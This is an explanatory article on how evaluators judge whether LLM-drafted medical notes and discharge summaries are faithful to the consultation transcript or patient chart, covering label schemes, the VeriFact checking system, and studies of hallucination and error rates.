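# Faithfulness of generated medical text to the source record: how evaluators decide whether a statement is supported, unsupported or contradicted

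## What does it mean for a generated medical note to be faithful to the record?

A generated text is faithful when it agrees with its source record, the material that evaluators check it against. In medicine, the text is usually a note, letter or summary that a large language model has drafted. The source record is either a transcript of the consultation or the notes and results in the patient's electronic health record. Evaluators look for the basis of each statement in the source record and label the statement supported, unsupported or contradicted. Faithfulness is narrower than accuracy, since a note can agree with its source and still be wrong about the patient.

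Many of these texts come from ambient AI scribes, which record the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and turn it into a draft note that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. At the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital system, more than 4,800 clinicians have used one across more than 3.5 million visits (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). These tools can also produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, cautions that a scribe's draft is not a direct record of the visit. Software captures sound, converts it to text and reshapes the text into documentation, and errors can enter at any of those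 steps.

Summaries of hospital stays are based on the chart instead of a conversation. A discharge summary contains a narrative called the brief hospital course, which describes the stay for whoever treats the patient next. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system that checks such narratives against the chart, includes one that a model wrote from the notes of a single admission. It describes a 77-year-old man who arrived with an infected bile duct, went into septic shock, needed a breathing tube, had a stent placed to drain the duct, and recovered enough to leave intensive care.

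Visit notes often follow a four-part layout known as SOAP, for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, credits the scheme to Larry Weed. The Subjective section holds what the patient reports: the complaint, its history, past illnesses, family and habits. The Objective section holds what the clinician measures or observes, such as vital signs, examination findings and test results. Stomach pain is a symptom, so it goes under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and goes under Objective. The Assessment uses both sections to give a diagnosis or a list of possible ones, and the Plan sets out tests, treatment, referrals and advice. The layout matters to someone checking the note because the first two sections mostly restate what somebody said or measured, while the Assessment may contain reasoning that nobody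 spoke aloud.

### A consultation to check against

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the documentation company Augnito, includes a sample consultation and the SOAP note generated from it. The patient is a man who has had burning pain in his upper stomach for about three weeks. It is worst after meals, sometimes wakes him at night and rises into his chest, and antacids help only briefly. He has had some nausea but no vomiting, swallows normally, has seen no blood in his stool, and may have lost a couple of pounds because eating hurts. For about six months he has taken 400 mg of ibuprofen nearly every day for a bad knee, not always with food. He also takes Zestril, a brand of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, and penicillin once gave him a rash. He drinks a glass of wine most evenings and quit smoking about ten years ago. His father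 had stomach trouble, ulcers as far as he recalls.

The doctor finds tenderness in the upper abdomen and nothing else of note. The doctor plans a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and two blood tests. The doctor also stops the ibuprofen, starts a proton pump inhibitor to protect the stomach lining, advises smaller meals and less wine, and asks to see the patient again in four weeks.

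Three statements give easy examples of the labels. The first two come from the generated note. The third is invented, because that note correctly records nausea without vomiting.

| Statement | What the transcript holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin. | Asked about drug allergies, he names penicillin and mentions a rash. | Supported |
| The patient is 54 years old. | Nobody gives his age. | Unsupported |
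| The patient has been vomiting. (invented) | He says he has not vomited. | Contradicted |

A statement is supported if the source record states it or, under some standards, lets a reader infer it. It is unsupported if the record neither establishes it nor conflicts with it, as when a note gives a patient's age as 54 but nothing in the transcript indicates how old he is. It is contradicted if it and something in the record cannot both be true, as when the note says the patient has been vomiting but he told the doctor he had not.

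The age shows how an unsupported detail can enter an otherwise careful note. As StatPearls explains, the history conventionally opens with the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. The reason came up in the conversation, and the doctor called the patient "Mr.", but nobody mentioned his age. The note says he is 54. That may be correct, but nothing in the transcript supports or contradicts it.

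Other parts of the same note are harder to label. For example, it lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, though the doctor never names a diagnosis. Graders disagree about how much such inference to allow.

### Truth, completeness and quality

A note can be faithful to the record and still be wrong about the patient. Suppose a chart contains an old, mistaken diagnosis of asthma. A summary that repeats the diagnosis matches its source, so a checker will mark it supported. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which treats whatever the chart contains as the truth about the patient. Charts contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied forward, and an older note may still contain an error that a newer one has corrected.

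A statement can also be true but have no basis in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found an example in machine summaries of BBC news. An article about the London mayoral race never mentioned the year, and one system's summary correctly put the election in 2016. They call such correct but unsupported information a factual hallucination. Clinicians often write statements of this kind too. The doctors who wrote the original hospital courses in the VeriFact study could draw on outpatient notes and bedside conversations, but the database used for checking held mainly intensive-care notes, imaging reports and heart reports, so much of what the doctors knew was missing from it.

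Factuality usually means agreement with the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from faithfulness in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but note that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", in which case the two words mean the same thing. "Factual accuracy" in a paper may therefore mean agreement with the world or with the source.

A note can be faithful without being complete. One that read only "allergic to penicillin" would be faithful to the consultation above but too incomplete to be useful to the next doctor. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured both faithfulness and completeness in 450 notes generated from primary-care consultations. To assess faithfulness, clinicians checked each sentence of the notes for evidence in the transcript and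 found none for 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). To assess completeness, they checked the transcripts for clinically relevant sentences that the notes had left out and found 1,712 among 49,590 (3.45%). The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully added or subtracted.

Overall quality covers more than faithfulness. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored generated and physician-written summaries from 1 to 5 on several scales. The generated summaries came closest to the physicians' on completeness (4.00 against 4.16) and fell furthest behind on readability (4.00 against 4.64), with correctness in between (4.52 against 4.90). A single overall score would have hidden these differences. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to judge only whether the document supports the summary, regardless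 of how well the summary reads.

### Where the three labels come from

The division of statements into supported, unsupported and contradicted comes from natural language inference, a task older than generated medical notes. In this task, a person or program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it supports a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs that made the task popular. Paid workers saw the caption of a photograph without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions, the example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The true caption for it said that animals were outdoors,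 the possible one that puppies were chasing a stick, and the false one that pets were sitting on a couch. These three types of caption are labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, which correspond to supported, unsupported and contradicted.

Two difficulties appeared even with photographs of dogs. First, when further workers labelled the same pairs, they agreed least about the neutral label. Their chance-corrected agreement (a score that discounts matches expected by luck) was 0.60 for neutral, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Second, whether two sentences contradict each other depends on what they refer to. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences to the same photograph. A single consultation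 gives a medical note a similar shared reference, but a chart that spans several admissions does so much less well.

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, applied the exercise to medicine. Four clinicians read sentences from the past-history sections of real patient notes and, for each, wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, producing 14,049 pairs in all. For a patient with type II diabetes, for example, it is definitely true that the patient has a chronic condition, it might be true that the patient has hypertension, and it is definitely false that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication. The instructions let the clinicians use their medical knowledge, but they applied it differently. In a pilot, two of them disagreed mainly over whether a statement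 was "definitely true" or "maybe true", because one would think of what generally holds while the other thought of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant.

In both collections the annotator is given the right premise, but someone checking a discharge summary first has to find it in a long chart. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) made that search part of the task in *FEVER*, which has 185,445 claims to verify against Wikipedia and label as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. They also set a strict bar for refuting a claim. They told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

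Research on summarisation divides unsupported text differently, which causes some confusion. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine summaries of 500 news articles and mark every stretch of text that the article did not support. These stretches were sorted by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in the document. Their intrinsic examples include a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but, in their words, "does not confirm" that he had held it. Nothing in the article rules that out either, so on the definitions used here the statement is unsupported.

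Two years later, the survey by Ji and colleagues redefined intrinsic as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. These definitions correspond to contradicted and unsupported, and they have spread so widely that Vachhani and colleagues attribute the contradiction definition to the 2020 paper. Intrinsic rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

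The news study also gives some idea of how often an unsupported addition is true. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the machine summaries were wrong. The BBC journalists' own one-line summaries contained unsupported material about as often as the machines' did (77%, against 73 to 79%), but the researchers presumed that material was correct because journalists know things that the article leaves out. The odds that an unsupported statement was true therefore depended heavily on who had written it. The systems were small by present standards, so the 90% figure is not a reliable estimate for current AI scribes.

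### What a clinician does with the label

Doctors should handle contradicted and unsupported statements differently. If the draft says the man with stomach pain has been vomiting, the doctor should correct it before signing. If it says he is 54, the doctor can check his date of birth and keep the line or fix it. Chung and colleagues use three labels instead of two (defined slightly differently from these) because a statement that the chart does not mention is either an invention or new information that the clinician wants to add, and the clinician has to find out which. Deleting every unsupported statement would remove true findings that were never spoken, such as a swollen ankle the doctor noticed but didn't mention.

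The labels "unsupported" and "contradicted" don't measure harm. An invented heart drug in the medication list could hurt someone, though it would only be labeled unsupported. If the note said to follow up in five weeks and the doctor had said four, that would be a contradiction, but it would hardly matter. Asgari and colleagues therefore graded severity separately. They judged that 84 of their 191 sentences without evidence could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had caught them.

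The doctor who was in the room can check most unsupported statements from memory or by asking the patient. An evaluator who grades the note weeks later can check them only against the source record.

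## What is checked, and against which record?

Before labelling anything in a discharge summary, an evaluator must decide how much text each label covers and which documents count as the record. Both decisions change the result. VeriFact, a checking system built by Chung and colleagues, is a useful main case because its developers tried more than one option for each decision. They described it in a preprint in January 2025 and in *NEJM AI* that December.

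### How VeriFact checks a summary

VeriFact cuts the summary into passages of roughly 100 words or fewer, breaking where the topic shifts. A language model then rewrites each passage as a list of atomic claims, short sentences that each assert one fact. It produced 30 claims from the hospital course of the 77-year-old man with the infected bile duct, including "The patient presented with nausea" and "The patient had a history of atrial fibrillation". Every note in the man's chart goes through the same process. VeriFact stores the resulting facts in a database, along with the type and time of the note each came from.

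The system then searches for facts related to the claim. An embedding model has already converted every fact into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. The simplest search returns the facts whose numbers are closest to those of the claim. A fuller version also matches shared words, then uses a second model, a reranker, to compare each candidate with the claim and reorder the results. The top 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts, depending on the setting, form the reference context, which is the only part of the chart that the automated judge receives.

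The judge, again a language model, reads the claim with its reference context, picks a label and writes a short reason. VeriFact uses its own three labels: Supported, Not Supported (the chart contradicts the claim or supports only part of it) and Not Addressed (the chart doesn't mention it). According to the summary, for example, the man needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes that the search returned, staff instead intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon after he got back to intensive care. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported. It labelled 27 of the 30 claims Supported, so VeriFact scored the summary as 90% supported.

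Chung and colleagues collected human labels to check whether such labels are right. They drew 100 patients at random from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two hospital courses, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by a model from the notes of that admission. The researchers split both texts into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements in total. Three of 25 clinicians labelled each statement, using a searchable copy of the chart and without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written the text. This took 1,618 hours, or a little under two and a half minutes per label. The majority label was final. For the 478 statements on which all three disagreed, two more clinicians gave labels, and a third joined the discussion if those two differed.

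The current release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements, to match the journal paper. The preprint's results are based on a slightly larger set.

### Sentences or atomic claims

The first sentence of the bile-duct summary contains nine atomic claims: one for the man's age and sex, one for his diagnosis, three for symptoms and four for past illnesses. The judge found support for seven of them but not for the vomiting or for a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Any single label for the whole sentence would be wrong about some of these claims. VeriFact's rule counts partial support as Not Supported, so the seven supported claims would fail along with the other two. If the same findings were scored by sentence instead of by claim, two of the summary's six sentences would fail and its score would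 drop from 90% to 67%.

Doctors' own prose is also hard to check because much of it doesn't consist of complete statements. In the human-written hospital courses, 19.8% of the sentences could not be judged. Some were instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. Others were fragments, often because sentence-splitting software handles lists and bullet points badly, and some were too vague. A model screened for these faults, and a clinician reviewed its decisions. One example the researchers gave the model was "Found to be supratherapeutic", which means that something was above its intended level but omits what it was. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same texts had such faults, because the model that extracts the claims turns fragments into full sentences with a subject. Clinicians also agreed more often about atomic claims than about sentences.

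The rewriting can also introduce errors. One generated summary said that a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram had shown no sign of an acute heart or lung problem, an infection of the heart's lining, or orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye). A reader with medical training matches each test to the conditions it can detect. The extracting model instead produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis," which is nonsense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart. Any negative label this claim receives counts against the summary, even though the original sentence was understandable, if loosely written.

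*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) catalogues similar faults in claims drawn from answers to patients' medical questions. One answer advised that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. A model split this into several claims. One was that the tests are rare, which the answer had raised only as a possibility. Another kept the recommendation but dropped the condition. Hospital notes contain plenty of conditional advice (return if the fever comes back, restart the drug if the kidneys recover), so the same faults could easily occur there. Huang and colleagues also point out that near-duplicate claims distort the score, because a single fact counts twice.

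The number of claims extracted from a text depends on the model that splits it. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and the much smaller Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. At those rates, if a 20-sentence summary contained one invented detail, o1-mini would extract 31 facts and Llama 3 8B would extract 12, giving error rates of 3% and 8%. The measured error rate would be zero if the model skipped the invented detail.

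The models often left content out of their fact lists. Expert reviewers read the lists for 20 notes and judged only one complete. Some lists for long notes had more than 200 facts and still missed content. The accuracy of the listed facts depended on the model. Reviewers rated all of GPT-4o's facts correct, though 12% were not fully atomic. They rated only 45% of Llama 3 8B's facts correct. In an automated comparison on discharge summaries, 97% of GPT-4o's facts followed from the note, but together they covered only 79% of its sentences. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well split notes more completely.

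Munnangi and colleagues split real clinical notes, which are harder to parse than the fluent prose of a generated summary. But VeriFact splits the chart as well as the summary. Any fact the splitter misses in the summary goes unchecked, while missing one in the chart keeps it out of the database, so a true claim that depends on it can look unsupported.

### What the search finds

A fact in the database may still not reach the judge. If the only fact that mentions a patient's lung disease ranks sixth and the judge is given only five facts, the judge will find no basis for a claim that the chart fully supports. Chung and colleagues measured this effect by varying the number of facts given to the judge and comparing VeriFact's labels with the clinicians' final labels. The table shows how often the labels matched. Each row uses the search settings that worked best with 50 facts.

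| Text and unit | 5 facts | 10 facts | 25 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 70.9% | 77.3% | 85.3% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 72.8% | 82.7% | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 53.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Of the settings the researchers varied, the number of facts mattered most. On model-written claims, going from 5 facts to 50 removed more than half of the disagreements, with no change to the judge or its instructions. They stopped at 50 because of hardware limits and thought more facts might help further. The gains were much smaller on doctor-written text, probably because much of it had no basis in the stored notes, so adding more facts from those notes could not support it.

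The values in the rows for sentences are slightly higher, but this may be because the judge received more of the chart, not because sentences are the better unit. VeriFact always used the same unit for the chart as for the summary, and a sentence held about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim, so the judge received far more of the chart with 50 sentences than with 50 claims.

Repetition in charts also uses up space on the list of retrieved facts. Clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and VeriFact removes a duplicate only if the wording is identical. In the breathing-tube example, one retrieved fact was that the patient was intubated "for the procedure" and the next was that he was intubated "for the procedures". With a limit of five facts, those two would have taken up two of the five places.

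The judge's label for a claim could change when the same facts were presented in a different order. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state resulted from his taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Of the seven facts the search returned, two attributed his mental state to an infection, and one, from a nurse's transfer note, recorded the drug mix-up without connecting it to his mental state. With the facts ranked by relevance, the judge labelled the claim Not Supported and cited the infection. With the facts in date order, it labelled the claim Supported and cited the nurse's note, which now came last. The best results with each ordering were close over the whole dataset, so Chung and colleagues concluded that the judge was not sensitive to order, which is true on average but not for every claim.

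The search can also cover too few admissions. When it was limited to the current hospital stay, agreement with the clinicians on model-written claims fell from 88.8% to 83.6%, even though the model had written its summaries from that stay alone. The clinicians could look through all of each patient's stored notes.

Searching further back can bring in old mistakes, however, such as a wrong diagnosis of asthma that a later note withdrew. VeriFact selects facts by how well they match the claim, regardless of date, so it may retrieve the plain statement that the patient has asthma but not the correction. A summary that correctly omits asthma gets no credit, because the system checks only what the summary contains.

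### When the evidence isn't in the record

A search can't find information that is missing from the stored record. The doctors who wrote the original summaries knew things that MIMIC-III leaves out, since it has no notes from ordinary wards, specialist consultants, the emergency department or outpatient clinics. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a patient is new to a hospital and earlier records haven't arrived, with VeriFact labeling much of an accurate summary Not Addressed.

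*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the content of discharge summaries is supported by the notes given to a model. Its method, FairSumEval, uses three texts for each hospital stay: those notes, the discharge summary the model wrote from them, and the physician's discharge summary. A language model splits both summaries into facts, then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary contains it. Across 200 MIMIC-III admissions, only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had identifiable support in the notes, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for the first two models tested.

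The physicians had not invented the other four-fifths. A discharge summary includes decisions that doctors make as the patient leaves, such as changes of medication and follow-up appointments, so earlier notes can't record them. The evidence also consisted only of notes, without the tables of laboratory results or medication orders. In 86 of the 200 admissions the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept the earliest and dropped the rest, which would tend to remove the notes closest to discharge. That cut does not explain the low figure, because even fewer of the physicians' facts (14.3%) had support in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted.

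FairSumEval's strict rule probably explains some of the unsupported facts. It counts a fact as supported only if the notes state or plainly paraphrase every meaningful detail, so a conclusion that a doctor drew from several findings fails. The models' summaries also suggest this, because about a third of their facts had no identifiable support even though the models worked only from the notes. Missing records can't explain that third, so it must come from the models' inferences, their inventions or errors in the checking.

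Evaluators often use the physician's summary as the record, but FairSumEval's second question shows that this can make correct facts look unsupported. The general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 6,814 facts that the notes supported, and more than half of them (3,574) were missing from the physicians' summaries. An evaluator with only those summaries would find no basis for the missing facts. The same comparison penalises a model for omitting facts that could not have been found in the notes. Llama's summaries covered 33% of the physicians' facts that the notes supported, and 2% of those that the notes did not support.

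Laboratory results and medication orders are often stored in tables, outside the notes. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, checks claims only against such tables. A language model translates each claim into a database query, which runs on the patient's tables of vital signs, laboratory results and medications. For "patient was given a vasodilator", the query has to find drugs that widen the blood vessels, but the medication table may contain only a name such as nitroprusside. DOSSIER therefore adds a large database of medical relationships, which records that nitroprusside is a vasodilator. The researchers tested the system on 4,250 claims, made by filling in templates with data from 100 MIMIC-III admissions. On the claims that needed both outside knowledge and two of the patient's tables, the best version was right 75% of the time, compared with 55% without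 the medical database and the tool that matches terms to it.

DOSSIER labels each claim True, False or Not Enough Information. If the query finds nothing, the label is Not Enough Information, because staff may have done something without recording it. This is sensible for a single event but gives odd results for counts. For the claim that a patient received a vasodilator at least twice, one recorded dose makes the label False, while no recorded dose makes it Not Enough Information. A query that crashes also gets Not Enough Information, so, as with VeriFact's short lists, a failed search can be mistaken for a chart with no relevant entry.

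DOSSIER could not process free-text notes, and FairSumEval's evidence left out the tables. If a potassium result appeared only in the laboratory table, DOSSIER could check a claim about it, but FairSumEval would treat the claim as unsupported. Using both notes and tables closes that gap but can expose conflicts between them. For example, a claim about a dose could match the doctor's note but contradict the medication table. In *EHRCon*, a dataset for checking notes against tables, Kwon, Kim and colleagues report that the two sources often disagree within a single patient's record because of awkward software and human error.

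A transcript and a chart can disagree in the same way. In the note about the man with stomach pain, the age of 54 is unsupported by the transcript. His chart would almost certainly contain a date of birth, so the chart would either support or contradict that age. The transcript supports his penicillin allergy, but if his chart read "no known drug allergies", a checker using only the chart would label the allergy contradicted. A doctor who trusted that label would delete a warning that belongs in both the note and the chart.

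## Which labels do evaluators use, and where do they draw the lines?

A statement's label depends partly on which labels the evaluator can choose from. Some schemes have only two, supported and not supported. Others add a label for inference, partial support or contradiction, and still others sort errors by type, such as invented or reversed facts. The schemes agree on clear cases, such as the penicillin allergy that the man with stomach pain mentioned to his doctor. They differ most on inferred diagnoses and statements that are only partly correct.

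### Supported or not

*Beyond Literal Summarization* uses two labels. A claim is Supported if the transcript states, paraphrases or summarises it, or if it is a medically reasonable inference from what was said. A claim is Hallucinated if the transcript neither mentions nor implies it, or directly contradicts it. Because Hallucinated covers both unsupported and contradicted claims, readers cannot tell from the total how many there were of each.

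The phrase "medically reasonable inference" leaves a lot of room, so the paper divides claims into five tiers, each with an example:

- Tier 1 is direct statement. The patient says he has a headache, and the note records a headache.
- Tier 2 is rewording. "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" (2a), or the brand name Glucophage becomes the generic name metformin (2b).
- Tier 3 is inference. The patient describes burning pain in the upper stomach and takes antacids, and the note says he probably has peptic ulcer disease.
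- Tier 4 is "speculated overreach", which adds something the conversation gives no basis for inferring, such as a family history of colorectal cancer that nobody mentioned.
- Tier 5 is contradiction. The patient denies drinking alcohol, and the note records something alcohol-related.

Tiers 1 to 3 count as Supported and Tiers 4 and 5 as Hallucinated. Under its instructions, the automated judge must always fail a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, a test nobody mentioned, or a diagnosis that the symptoms don't suggest. The researchers' first version of the judge was much stricter and failed anything the speakers had not stated directly.

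Inference can have a label of its own instead. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, audited ten discharge reports from inpatient rehabilitation, some generated and some written by clinicians. They split each report into phrases and used three labels, plus a fourth for headings, which they excluded:

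- No hallucination: the clinical progress notes explicitly support the information.
- Deduction: the notes do not state it, but a clinician could reasonably infer it.
- Hallucination: the notes do not support it and a clinician could not infer it, or it is clearly incorrect.

Because this scheme counts deductions separately, readers can decide whether to treat them as supported. With a two-label scheme, they have to accept the standard the evaluators chose. However, this scheme's last label combines unsupported and contradicted statements, so the results can't show how often a report conflicts with the notes.

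### Silence and conflict

In the VeriFact study, clinicians saw a one-line definition of each of the three labels on their screens. A claim was Supported if the record fully supported it, Not Supported if it was "not supported, partially supported, or contradicted", and Not Addressed if the record did not mention it. Read literally, the last two labels overlap, because a claim that the record never mentions is also not supported by it. The clinicians also had a flowchart and could tick a box to mark a claim as unclear.

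The automated judge's instructions avoid the overlap by ordering the decisions. The judge first checks whether the retrieved facts address the claim at all. If they don't, it labels the claim Not Addressed. If they do, it labels the claim Supported when the facts fully support it and Not Supported otherwise.

Chung and colleagues gave the judge three worked examples, which show the intended standard more clearly than the definitions do. In the first, the claim is that a blood test showed poorly controlled diabetes, and the result was 6.8%. The label is Not Supported. The explanation wrongly calls 6.8% normal (doctors diagnose diabetes from 6.5%), but the label is still reasonable because 6.8% is within the usual treatment target. In the second, the claim is that a patient has severe cardiac disease, and his heart pumps out only 23% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The label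 is Supported although no note uses the words "severe cardiac disease", so the judge is allowed to interpret measurements.

The third example concerns an allergy to penicillin. The retrieved facts list allergies to latex and to cefazolin, an antibiotic from a related family. The label is Not Addressed, so the list of other allergies is not taken as evidence for or against this one. *Beyond Literal Summarization* places a nearly identical case in Tier 5, as a direct contradiction. The claim is that the man with stomach pain is allergic to sulfonamides, another group of antibiotics, when he had named only penicillin.

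The sulfonamide claim is unsupported on the definitions used here, though there is a case for each answer. When the doctor asked the man whether he had any known drug allergies, he answered "penicillin", which suggests that he has no others. But he didn't say so, and a person can be allergic to two drugs, just as Shakira could hold two citizenships in the FEVER instructions.

Another example in the same paper errs in the other direction. The example for Tier 4 is a patient who says there is "no family history" and a note that records a family history of diabetes, which is a contradiction on any ordinary reading. The mix-up doesn't affect the paper's own results, since Tiers 4 and 5 both count as Hallucinated, but a count of contradictions based on the tiers would be unreliable.

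### Half-right statements

Partial support is where the choice of labels can change a result most. The clearest evidence comes from a study of medical question answering, which checks claims against practice guidelines instead of patient records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen language models answer 222 clinical questions and attach word-for-word quotes from the guidelines to each claim. An automated judge then read each claim with its quotes and gave one of four verdicts:

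- Fully supported: nothing in the claim goes beyond what the quotes establish.
- Partially supported: at least one point has a basis in the quotes, and at least one other has none.
- Not supported: no part of the claim has a basis in the quotes.
- Contradicted: the claim and the quotes are in conflict.

Of 7,049 claims across the fourteen models, the judge labelled 3,902 fully supported, 3,027 partially supported, 118 not supported and 2 contradicted. The pass rate is 55% if partial support counts as a failure and 98% if it counts as support. Zhang and colleagues report both rates for each model, calling them strict and lenient. The gap was especially wide for Claude Opus 5, at 37.8% strict and 99.7% lenient.

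They also classified the problems in claims that the quote did not fully support. In 87% of cases, the problem was an unsupported addition, where the quote supported part of the claim and the rest had no basis in it. For instance, one claim was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote recommended the drug and the dose but did not mention when to start. The other problems were subtler, with some claims changing "should" to "must", some extending advice about one group of patients to everyone, and a few presenting an association as a cause. Similar changes can occur in a medical note, as when "possible pneumonia" in the chart becomes "pneumonia" in the summary.

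A claim can be labelled partially supported because the model quoted too little of its source, even if it invented nothing. This was usually the case for Claude Opus 5. It had 345 partially supported claims with unsupported additions, and the researchers found the missing evidence for 316 of them in the guideline sections it had read. Length also mattered, since a short quote can miss more of the points in a long sentence. Claude Opus 5's strict rate was 59.3% for its shortest claims and 28.1% for its longest.

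VeriFact labels a statement Not Supported both when the chart contradicts it and when the chart supports only part of it. A rise in the Not Supported rate could therefore mean more contradictions or just more sentences with one unsupported detail. Splitting text into atomic claims reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, the claim that the man with the infected bile duct "was intubated due to worsening septic shock" is supposed to be atomic, but it asserts both an event and a cause. The nursing notes confirm the intubation but give a different cause.

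That claim would also be hard to label under the four-verdict scheme. The record supports one of its points and conflicts with another, so both "partially supported" and "contradicted" fit. The short definitions don't include a rule for which verdict takes priority. One sentence in a grading guide could settle this, for example that any conflict outweighs partial support. When Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between judges and human annotators, they merged the last two verdicts and kept three grades: full, partial and neither. Their set contained only two contradictions, so the merger made little difference, but in medical notes it would hide the errors that a doctor most needs to correct.

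The five tiers of *Beyond Literal Summarization* don't include partial support either. But the judge must label a claim Hallucinated if it introduces information that has no basis in the transcript and can't reasonably be inferred, so one invented detail fails the whole claim. The definitions in the rehabilitation audit don't cover partly correct phrases, so the grader has to decide, though short phrases are less likely than full sentences to be partly correct.

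### Errors sorted by type

Other evaluators sort mistakes by type. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for the scribe company Tortus AI, did this on CREOLA, a platform they built for clinicians to review generated notes. They call a sentence without evidence in the transcript a hallucination, and sorted the 191 they found into four types.

- Fabrication (82 sentences): the text contains information that the transcript gives no evidence for.
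- Negation (56): the text negates a clinically relevant fact.
- Contextual (33): the text mixes topics that are otherwise unrelated in the context.
- Causality (20): the text speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support.

Negation corresponds to "contradicted". Asgari and colleagues considered these errors the most concerning because they conflicted with the consultation and a later reader could not tell which version was true. Fabrication mostly corresponds to "unsupported", but it probably also includes some contradictions. For example, a note that gives a dose of 800 mg when the patient said 400 mg contradicts the patient without negating anything, so fabrication is the closest type available. Contradictions therefore made up at least about three in ten of the hallucinations.

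Causality errors are unsupported on a literal standard. In the stomach-pain consultation, the doctor stopped the ibuprofen but never said it had caused the pain, so a note attributing the pain to the drug would be a causality error. A grader who allows inference might accept it. Contextual errors could be either unsupported or contradicted. For example, a note that moved the father's ulcers into the patient's own history would mix two topics, and the statement would be unsupported because nobody said whether the patient had ever had an ulcer.

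The mix of types varies widely between settings. A Japanese hospital study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, used the same four types and found 19 hallucinations: 12 contextual errors, 6 fabrications, 1 causality error and no negations. The numbers are small, and the difference could come from the documents, the software or how reviewers understood "contextual".

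Patient-safety researchers use broader classes. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident the doctor's, and the residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. Two reviewers sorted the 127 errors into four classes:

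| Class | Definition | Errors | Closest label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is left out | 88 | None, since there is no statement to label |
| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant information is added | 10 | Unsupported |
| Wrong output | The response is incorrect | 10 | Usually contradicted |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is technically correct but wrong for the clinical context | 19 | Supported |

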